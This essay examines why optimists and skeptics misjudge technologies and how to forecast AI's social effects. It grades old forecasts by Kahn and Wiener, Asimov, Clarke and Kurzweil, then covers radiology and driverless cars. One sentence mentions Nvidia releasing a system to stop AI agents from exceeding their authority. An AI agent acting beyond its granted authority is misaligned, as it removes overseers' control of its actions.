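# Why optimists and skeptics misjudge transformative technologies, and how to forecast AI's social effects with equal caution toward both

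## What is being forecast, and who counts as an optimist or a skeptic

People who expected little of the airplane misjudged it, and so did people who expected only good from it. Wilbur Wright, who had built and flown the first one with his brother Orville, said in 1909 that no airship would ever fly from New York to Paris and that the machine would never be a load-carrier. In 2025, the world's airlines carried nearly five billion travelers and 71.5 million tonnes of cargo, according to IATA's *Annual Review 2026* (2026). Orville recalled in 1917, in the third year of the First World War, that the brothers had thought their invention would make further wars practically impossible.

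Both remarks appear in Smithsonian Education's *Flight's Future*, a small collection of the Wrights' writings. They are examples of technology forecasting, which means predicting what an invention will do and what will follow from it. Much of the current argument concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Some people expect AI to end human life within about ten years, while a Nobel laureate in economics expects it to raise productivity by roughly half a percent over the same period. Some of that disagreement is real, but some arises because people are predicting different things.

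### Four links in a forecast

A forecast may be about a technology's capability, meaning what experts can get it to do, even if only once. It may also be about diffusion, the spread of a working technology into everyday use; about output and work, meaning how much more an economy produces and which jobs grow or shrink; or about welfare, meaning who ends up better or worse off. Each of these depends on the one before it, since a technology has to be built before it can spread, and used before it can change anyone's job.

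In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between capability, deployment and the start of measurable social change. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They observe that computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast economic change, so a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. However, a dangerous capability can do harm before many people use it.

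In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. Wording also affects estimates, so slow diffusion cannot account for all of the 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues report that a change of framing within a single definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. The medians had also shifted since the previous year, when they were 2060 and 2164.

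A forecast that is right at one link can be wrong at the next, and vice versa. Daron Acemoglu, the laureate with the half-percent forecast, gives speech recognition as a cautionary example in an essay published in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, yet consumers got almost nothing from the technology for two decades because of a corporate acquisition, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Someone who predicted in 1997 that accurate dictation would lead to offices without keyboards would have been right about capability but wrong about diffusion.

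Theodore Modis made the opposite mistake about the internet. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then fast, then levels off, to the number of internet users. He expected use to settle at around 72%, though he offered the figure as notional. Fisher and Severini point out in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that use in the United States is now near 92%. Nobody doubted by 2005 that the internet worked, so his mistake was only about how far it would spread.

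With nuclear power, the forecast failed later in the chain. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers in 1954 that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors worked, but household electricity is still metered. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts that the president of Cleveland's electric company called the idea a myth at the time, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Someone who agreed with Strauss about the physics could still make that objection. Wellock also shows that Strauss was speaking for himself, and that neither the industry nor more sober analysts at the Atomic Energy Commission shared his prediction.

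The Wrights' own forecasts were also partly right and partly wrong. Wilbur reasoned that no known motor could run for the four days an Atlantic crossing would take. That was probably fair about motors in 1909, but he misjudged capability when he concluded that no aircraft would ever make the crossing. In the same statement he made a better forecast about use, observing that inventions usually create new needs and that the eventual use of the airship was what people could least predict. The brothers also made a military forecast, that aerial observation would rule out surprise attacks. By Orville's account in 1917 it had, because each side knew exactly what the other was doing. Their forecast about welfare failed. They had expected governments to see that surprise was impossible and stay at peace, but instead neither side could win, and Orville expected the war to go on for years.

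Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of each of the four links in the chain, provided that the earlier ones hold. Their confidence in the whole story should then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. This is why long, detailed stories deserve suspicion, whether they end in abundance or in ruin. But large change may arrive by several routes, and a forecaster who calculates the probability of only one will underestimate the overall chance of such change.

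### Size and sign

An effect has a size, which is how large it is, and a sign, which is whether it is good or bad, and for whom. Fisher and Severini treat size as the question to settle first and sort the AI debate into people who expect a transformation and people who doubt it. This groups people who expect AI to cure every disease with people who expect it to kill everyone, so a second axis, sign, is needed.

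An optimist expects a technology's effects on society to be entirely beneficial. Stephen Messer fits this definition. In his Fortune commentary *The death of humanity* (2026), he denies that any such death is coming and foresees "the most magical age in human history". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, comes close. He has put the chance that the world will end in 2030 at 0%, as Hong reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026), and has dismissed talk of AI reducing jobs, as Afifi-Sabet reports in *People talk about AI reducing jobs — complete nonsense* (2026). Yet Huang also calls safety paramount, and in September 2026 Nvidia released a system to stop AI agents from exceeding their authority, which suggests that the company expects some bad effects.

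A skeptic doubts that a technology will change the economy or society much. Daron Acemoglu is the best-known current example. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he expects total factor productivity to rise by about 0.55% over the next decade, and firms to be able to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term. Some skeptics accept that AGI may come soon but expect decades to pass before it affects the economy. Acemoglu doubts both that AGI will come soon and that AI will change the economy much in the near term, and he holds that very large gains from automation would require something close to AGI.

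A pessimist expects large effects that are mainly harmful. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

The view that AI's effects are harmful but fall far short of extinction has no common name. The writer Brian Merchant takes this view in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (Merchant, 2026). He rejects the idea that AI will exterminate the human race but thinks that what big technology companies are already doing is bad enough.

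Acemoglu partly fits that category too. In October 2026 the economist posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, which Joshua Gans reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). Acemoglu agrees there that AI is potentially very important and transformative, but suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and considers that dangerous. These views are compatible with the 0.55% forecast, because a ten-year productivity figure and a view of what AI could eventually do to a democracy concern different links and different dates. The labels "optimist", "skeptic" and "pessimist" therefore describe forecasts better than people.

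### The basic terms

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen by some date. "Better than even within ten years" commits the speaker to a probability and a date, unlike "AI could be dangerous," which can never turn out false. The date matters as much as the number. Huang's 0% runs to 2030 and Soares's better-than-even odds run to about 2036, so the two figures are compatible even though Huang and Soares plainly disagree.

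Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 events rated at 70% will occur. A single outcome is weak evidence of calibration, since an event rated at 20% should still happen one time in five. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. For this reason, scorers often prefer the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes. A single occurrence refutes a forecast of exactly zero. Yet no evidence can change the mind of someone who truly holds that forecast, because Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, multiplies the old probability by a factor, and zero times anything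 is zero.

Such checks are not yet possible for AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that experts necessarily lack a track record on this question, and that good calibration on short-range questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Huang compares AI with cars, which became safer as they developed. Acemoglu compares the spread of AI with that of electricity, which took decades. In Gans's reading, Acemoglu would also have society handle AI more like a human-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Anyone who accepts one of these comparisons has already mostly accepted a forecast, such as that AI will become safer or that it will take decades to spread. Forecasters therefore need to defend their choice of reference class, and those who offer only one comparison usually haven't done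 so.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and economists use it as their main measure of what technology adds to growth. They calculate its growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × labor growth)

Suppose output rises by 3% in a year while capital, such as machines and buildings, rises by 4% and hours worked rise by 1%. If owners of capital receive 40% of income and workers 60%, the extra capital and labor explain 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 percentage points of the growth. The remaining 0.8 is TFP growth. Acemoglu's 0.55% is a total for ten years, or about 0.055 points a year. The matching ten-year figure for gross domestic product (GDP) is higher, at 1% or 1.5%, since GDP can also grow through added capital. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*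 compares two 2024 papers that use the same formula but reach very different results because their authors chose different inputs. TFP also doesn't measure how gains are distributed, so it can rise while many workers lose.

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. A roulette player knows the odds, and a car insurer can estimate them from millions of past drivers, but forecasters of advanced AI can do neither. Sarma and colleagues found that even coworkers with the same training and data often disagree widely about timing and risk. People who accept the same forecast may also act on it differently, because a government official and a venture capitalist, for example, can weigh security against innovation differently. Forecasters still have some usable information about the near future, such as trends in computing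 power.

### Symmetric caution

Symmetric caution means holding predictions of large and small change, and of good and bad effects, to the same standard of evidence. Every forecaster has to say which link the claim is about and by what date, which past cases support it and why those cases were chosen, and what observation would count against it. This applies equally to Soares's better-than-even odds of catastrophe, Huang's 0%, and Acemoglu's 0.55%. A small number is as much a prediction as a large one, so it shouldn't be accepted just because nobody has refuted it.

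Motives and temperament call for the same even treatment. Hong notes that full-speed AI development helps Nvidia sell chips, and Huang suspects the heads of rival AI companies of having ulterior motives for their warnings. Both suspicions are reasons to examine the evidence more closely, but they don't refute a forecast. The influence of temperament is harder to see. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped start the current AI boom, has attributed the split between utopians and pessimists to disposition, and his own worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Among optimists, Masley (2026) admits in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* that he is drawn toward beliefs about AI because of the kind of person holding them would make him.

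A forecaster can hold optimists and skeptics to the same standard and still find one view more likely than the other. In October 1903, less than two months before the Wrights flew, the astronomer Simon Newcomb explained in a magazine why people could not fly, according to *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the brothers' reception. The New York Times had put flying machines a million years off just 69 days before the first flight, according to Funnell's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn’t Fly For A Million Years* (2025). A reader in 1904 who gave Newcomb's argument and the Wrights' flights a 50% chance each would have looked balanced but would have ignored the best evidence available, the flights themselves.

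Equal caution also doesn't mean taking the midpoint between forecasts. AI researchers' median forecasts are 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for an economy in which machines do every job. The midpoint, 2081, is not a forecast of either event.

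## How old technology forecasts scored when they were checked

Simon Newcomb's argument against human flight and Lewis Strauss's prediction of electricity "too cheap to meter" are famous because they failed. People who collect bad predictions keep the ones that make readers laugh, including promises by early AI researchers. Successful predictions are just as easy to collect. The Marginalian's *Why Science-Fiction Writers Are So Good at Predicting the Future* (2014) credits Arthur C. Clarke with foreseeing the iPad in 1968, Isaac Asimov with online education and Douglas Adams with ebooks, and praises such writers' "formidable track record".

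Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, observed that most arguments on the subject rest on lists of either successful or failed predictions. Both kinds of list suffer from selection bias because their compilers chose predictions by how they turned out. If a writer publishes 200 predictions and one in ten comes true, an admirer can quote 20 hits and a critic can quote 180 misses, both accurately. Researchers can avoid this bias by collecting a forecaster's predictions without regard to their outcomes and then grading them all. A handful have done this, or come close.

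### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had eight experts with industrial or academic backgrounds grade the list independently on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "not yet" and 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% passed, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016).

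The forecasts the panel rated highest included pervasive business use of computers, satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and cheap worldwide communication, perhaps through "light pipes". The panel gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion. The experts disagreed most about the vaguest forecasts, such as new techniques for physical fitness.

Accuracy differed widely between fields. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication correct, while none of the other eight fields, which included transportation, health, materials and defense, got above about 50%. Albright explains this by the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost, trends already visible in 1967. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trends going. The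 explanation is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the scores, and one field out of nine could stand out for other reasons.

Whether 45% is a good result depends partly on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they themselves would probably endorse 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. Suppose this means that they were 90% confident in each forecast. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a hit at 90% then costs (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a miss costs (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. With 45% hits and 55% misses, the average is:

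0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45

Someone who answered "50%" to every item would have scored 0.25, because the squared error is always 0.5², whether or not the prediction comes true. On this reading, two of the best-known futurists of their time did worse than that.

The reason becomes clearer if the score is split in two. When a forecaster gives every item the same confidence *c*, and a share *h* of the items comes true:

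Brier score = *h*(1 − *h*) + (*c* − *h*)²

The first term is 0.2475 for the whole list, and no single level of confidence could have reduced it. The second term, 0.2025, is the penalty for overconfidence. For computers and communication, where *h* was about 0.8, the same 90% confidence gives 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, which is better than 0.25. Kahn and Wiener were only slightly overconfident about computers but far too confident about nearly everything else.

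But Kahn and Wiener may not have meant 90%. Before their remark, they claimed that a "responsible opinion" could be found giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and perhaps they agreed only with that. If "a great likelihood" means 65%, the score falls to about 0.29, which is still worse than answering "50%" throughout. Muehlhauser leans toward the 90% reading because the same book has a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so the items on the main list should have been above 83%. Kahn and Wiener also denied that the book was an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, which seems inconsistent with listing very likely innovations. They were overconfident on either reading, though by how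 much is uncertain.

### Larger collections

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) used about 300 forecasts to test whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best for predicting when. As Tarsney (2023) notes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the paper reports evidence of "a worse success rate than a random guess" for long-term forecasts.

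Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up from the same group, restricted to forecasts of ten years or more but covering more subjects. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 769 forecasts from 16 documents by bodies such as NASA, the United Nations and the Club of Rome, and established the outcome of 435. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kahn and Wiener got 12 of 32 (38%) under this rule. Albright's panel had scored them at about 45%, using a different test and a different selection of forecasts from the same book.

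Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 38% for those that used computer models or similar tools, 30% for scenarios, and 16% for expert opinion. The 16% figure is weak evidence against experts in general, because nearly all of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study.

Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time and economic forecasts 18%, the lowest rate of the six subjects. This gap is what one would expect if each step from capability to diffusion to output adds its own chance of error. But more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios, so the method may account for some of the gap.

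Mullins found almost no difference in success rate between forecasts of ten years (34%), eleven to twenty years (33%) and longer (36%), which seems to contradict the earlier study. The 30% rule probably helps to explain this, because it allows a ten-year forecast a six-year window and a thirty-year forecast an eighteen-year window.

The report concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but expert opinion scored 17% after outliers were removed. The test could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and Mullins counted any method not shown to be worse as better. Trend extrapolation and modeling scored well above 21%, but the data don't establish whether experts did better or worse than guessing.

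### The successes nobody predicted

Checking what forecasters wrote down shows what they exaggerated but seldom what they overlooked. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, looked for both errors. MIT's magazine *Technology Review* named ten "breakthrough technologies" in 2001 and ten a year from 2003, and promised that they would soon have a profound impact on the economy. Funk looked up sales of the 40 technologies on the lists for 2001 and 2003 to 2005, mostly using 2015 figures. Only data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage had passed $10 billion. Another 14, including nanowires and T-rays, had sales below $100 million, and seven were too vague for Funk to identify a market.

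Meanwhile, eight technologies that the magazine had never listed passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk suspects that the magazine's editors relied too heavily on academic scientists, since many of their picks sound like research fields. The big successes, both listed and unlisted, depended on rapidly improving chips and internet connections, which fits Albright's explanation for the good forecasts of 1967.

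Funk also compares the magazine's four successes in 40 with Kahn and Wiener's rate of over 40%, but the comparison is unfair because the tests differed. Albright's panel asked whether an innovation had materialized, which mostly tests capability, whereas sales of $10 billion require large-scale diffusion. The cutoff date matters too. Natural language processing, the field behind today's chatbots, was on the 2001 list, and Funk's figures put it at one to five billion dollars. Funk defends the cutoff by arguing that forecasts more than ten or fifteen years ahead are of little use to decision makers. That is reasonable for choosing investments, but it doesn't distinguish editors who were early from editors who were wrong. Funk found the eight omissions by searching the business press for winners, so they show that the magazine missed large changes but not how often forecasters miss them.

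### "Fine", or 7%

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people make long-range forecasts when nobody has selected them for being right. He chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-20th century, who were famous for their stories. The consultancy Arb Research extracted the predictions from about a third of their nonfiction and scored each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated how difficult each prediction was, from 1 for what everyone already knew to 5 for a prediction with no trend to extrapolate from.

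In Arb's report *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) judges that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky's verdict is his title, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The percentages below are calculated from Karnofsky's counts of predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / incorrect / ambiguous | 23 / 29 / 14 | 129 / 148 / 48 | 19 / 41 / 7 |
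| Hit rate, leaving out ambiguous cases | 44% | 47% | 32% |
| Hit rate, counting ambiguous cases as misses | 35% | 40% | 28% |
| Capability only, leaving out ambiguous cases | 73% | 51% | 41% |
| Effects on economy or culture, leaving out ambiguous cases | 32% | 40% | 19% |
| Difficult predictions, leaving out ambiguous cases | 48% | 58% | 6% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein got one difficult prediction right out of 17. All three writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would interact with the economy or culture, as in Mullins's data. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* similarly concludes that the future of technology was fairly easy to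 foresee but human nature wasn't.

Karnofsky rates the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil almost as favorably, placing his record between "mediocre" and "fine". He relies on two gradings of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, true or weakly true predictions were about as common as false or weakly false ones, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. A strict grader found that 4 of 59 Kurzweil predictions on a list Wikipedia once carried, or about 7%, came true as written and on time.

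Part of the gap arises because the graders worked from different lists, but their scoring rules matter more. Lenient graders give credit for "weakly true", while strict ones count a near miss as a miss. The score also depends on how the votes are combined. Several volunteers rated the 2019 predictions on a scale from true to false, and about 12% of all their votes were for "true". Averaging the votes on each prediction instead leaves only 3 of 105 predictions closest to "true".

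Scores also depend on how a grader treats predictions that come true late. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s. No useful version existed then, so a strict grader would mark the prediction wrong, but phones can translate now. Karnofsky thinks such a forecaster may turn out to be prescient and merely early. Other predictions were wrong under any grading rule, such as Kurzweil's 2001 claim that within ten years life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year.

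Strict grading suits a reader who has to commit money or policy to a date, while lenient grading suits one who, like Karnofsky, wants to know which developments deserve attention. He has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he thinks the argument deserves a serious hearing even if AI forecasts are only as good as Asimov's. This seems right, since a 40% chance of an enormous change would be worth preparing for. But the record doesn't establish that chance, because a hit rate on hundreds of assorted predictions is weak evidence about any one of them, and Karnofsky accepts that AI forecasts might instead resemble Heinlein's. He guesses that they are better than either, because today's forecasters have put in far more work and often trained themselves in calibration, but there is no long-range record yet to test that guess.

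### Why a hit rate is hard to interpret

Muehlhauser looked for lessons in such records and was mostly disappointed. One obstacle is vague wording. One forecast from 1964 was that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can grade it without deciding how accurate "reliable" means. Another from that year was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and a chess computer might or might not count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was precise enough to grade, and it was wrong, since the actual figure was about 370.

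Even a precise forecast can be hard to check, because the facts may be missing. Someone predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the actual number, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, which is why so much effort has gone into interpreting one sentence by Kahn and Wiener. Later exercises, such as a large forecasting tournament in 2022, asked participants for numerical forecasts. Few of the older forecasters had much reason to be careful, because their sponsors rarely planned to check the results. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever checked them.

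The lack of a baseline is probably the most serious problem. Someone who predicts only that the sun will rise will be right 100% of the time, so a hit rate means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser would compare forecasts with a poll of educated people from the same time, or with a straight-line extension of past trends, but such comparisons rarely exist. He finds Mullins's baseline, an imaginary guesser that scores 21%, unconvincing. Comparisons between methods are also weak because nobody assigned the methods at random. In Mullins's collection, trend extrapolation was used mainly for population, agriculture and space technology, so its lead over scenarios may be due as much to those subjects as to the method.

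The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of forecasts about world politics. His experts gave probabilities for questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on that question, which gave a baseline for judging the experts. The forecasts ran from one to 25 years, although few of those beyond five years had come due when the book appeared. Tetlock later wrote that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Tarsney points out that it was still significantly above chance, although people often quote Tetlock's line as proof that experts know nothing about the longer term.

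Tetlock and colleagues returned to the longer forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Slow-moving variables give long-range forecasters a better chance than most. But most borders stay where they are for decades, so a forecaster who always predicts "no change" will usually be right, and experts add something only if they do better than that rule, not just better than random guessing. Skill at forecasting slow-moving variables also may not carry over to rapid technological change.

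### Testing Amara's law

Amara's law, a popular saying, could reconcile the exaggerations with the oversights. It holds that people expect too much of a new technology in the short run and too little in the long run. People usually credit it to Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organization in California, but the idea was in circulation earlier. In *Libraries of the Future* (1965), the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten.

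If Amara's law holds, events should tend to arrive later than short-range forecasts predicted and earlier than long-range forecasts predicted. Fye et al. found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. Mullins plotted timing errors against the length of the forecast and found no pattern, apart from a slight slope that came from twelve extreme cases. Even that slope was the opposite of what the law predicts, because events arrived later relative to the forecast as forecasts got longer. But Mullins covered only forecasts of ten years or more, so the short-run half of the law went largely untested.

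The timing data are also incomplete, because an event that never happened has no date. Mullins could calculate timing errors for only 236 of the 423 forecasts in the analysis. Some of the other 187 were wrong predictions that things would stay as they were, but many were predictions of a change that didn't come. Early and late arrivals may therefore balance among the events that happened, even though forecasters on the whole expected too much.

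About two-thirds of the events that RAND experts predicted in 1964 had not happened when Mullins's team checked. Those that did happen came, on average, about six years sooner than the experts had said. Some of that earliness may come from misreading the predictions, because a few of the predicted inventions already existed. For instance, the experts foresaw a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Still, the same experts seem to have expected too many events and to have been too cautious about how soon the ones that happened would come.

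Amara's law is about the size of a technology's effects, and dates are only a proxy for that. Funk's sales figures are a closer measure, and they fit the law badly. Smartphones and cloud computing, which the magazine's editors overlooked, grew large within little more than a decade, while most of the editors' picks were still small after the same interval. Kurzweil's forecast of life expectancy failed in the short run, as the law would predict, but nobody yet knows whether the law's long-run half will hold.

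The law, as normally used, is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts. Any early disappointment confirms the first half, and any later success confirms the second. People who quote it rarely mention technologies that disappointed and never recovered, such as human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion. A slow start is therefore equally poor evidence for and against large effects later.

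## Why forecasts of change run too high

Kahn and Wiener expected nearly all of their hundred innovations to arrive by 2000, and fewer than half did. RAND's 1964 experts also expected far more than happened. Wishful thinking may explain some of this, but people also reach such forecasts by reasoning that seems sound at the time. They see a machine do one hard thing and conclude that it will soon do most things, that customers will soon rely on it, or that the people who do that work will lose their jobs. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence than the machine's first success.

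### Early AI and what a demonstration proves

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He expected them to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future". He also predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and computers would write music that critics took seriously. Simon had some grounds for excitement, since he and Allen Newell had recently written a program that proved theorems in logic.

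A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a chess match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The first AI researchers had also expected great chess to reveal the principles behind all intelligent behavior, according to a 1983 account cited in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts. But the 1997 winner, IBM's Deep Blue, played superb chess and could do nothing else. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) calls this kind of error confusing performance with competence. People judge a stranger's general ability from a single task, which usually works because a person who plays good chess can also hold a conversation. This fails with machines because one that does a task well may lack the other abilities a person would have.

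In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby at many times the expense, and one equal to the baby Newton for a little more. No one had yet built even the lizard-level machine. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978, and that machines could then tackle the hardest problems in science. By 1970, he had pushed his estimate back sixteen years, to 1994, give or take ten years.

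Some of the period's most famous predictions are weaker evidence than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". An essay in The American Interest dates the line to 1956 and, like most quotations of it, omits the passage that follows, in which Simon said people would keep the jobs where they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unusual problems and serving customers face to face. In context, his economic forecast looks moderate, but his forecast of capability was still wrong, since no machine in 1980 came close to doing every kind of work a person could.

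A 1970 quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, is more doubtful. The reporter Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a rebuttal. Darrach also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and wrote that a robot called Shakey could roam the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later recalled thinking that success might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. Minsky's undisputed forecasts were also bold. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

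Many of their colleagues disagreed. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% expected them to take more than 50. After about 1973, few experts expected such machines in the medium term. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that perform one specialized task for a business. The failed forecasts came mainly from a small group over about fifteen years, soon after their first successes, so the history doesn't support the popular claim that AI researchers have always put human-level machines twenty years away.

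### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Those ten years have now passed. AI systems help to detect abnormalities, measure tumors and pick out urgent scans, and some draft preliminary interpretations, according to *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026). Yet hospitals can't find enough radiologists. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez), and *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a continuing shortage and fast-growing numbers of scans in November 2026. Siddiqui has ties to HOPPR,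 an imaging-AI company, and so has a reason to stress the problem, but the salaries also suggest a shortage. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technicians, but this is weaker evidence against Hinton's prediction because technicians operate the scanners and don't interpret the images.

Software can get better at a job while employers still compete for people to do it. Suppose reading images takes 60% of a radiologist's day and AI cuts this time by a third. The radiologist's total work per scan then falls by 20%. If the number of scans rises by 25%, the saving disappears, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Radiologists also have to check the software's work. As Wu points out, people can safely delegate a task only if they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

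Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, but his advice depended on the timing. Becoming a radiologist in the United States takes at least nine years after college, so a student who entered medical school in 2016 could have qualified in about 2025, in the middle of a shortage. Even if software replaces radiologists in 2040, that student will have had fifteen years of well-paid work that patients needed.

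Promises about driverless cars came with dates, so they are easier to check. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) tracks 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017, and reports that none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 had come true.

Driverless taxis nevertheless carry large numbers of people. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total. It was operating in 15 US cities by late October 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The latest three to open to everyone were San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). In California alone, the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

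Whether the executives were late or wrong depends on what they promised. In 2017 a "self-driving car" usually meant one that a family could own and that needed no human help. Waymo's cars are taxis that serve limited areas, and remote staff advise them when they get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that staff fell behind, and stationary taxis blocked intersections. The business is also less profitable than people once imagined driverless taxis would be. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

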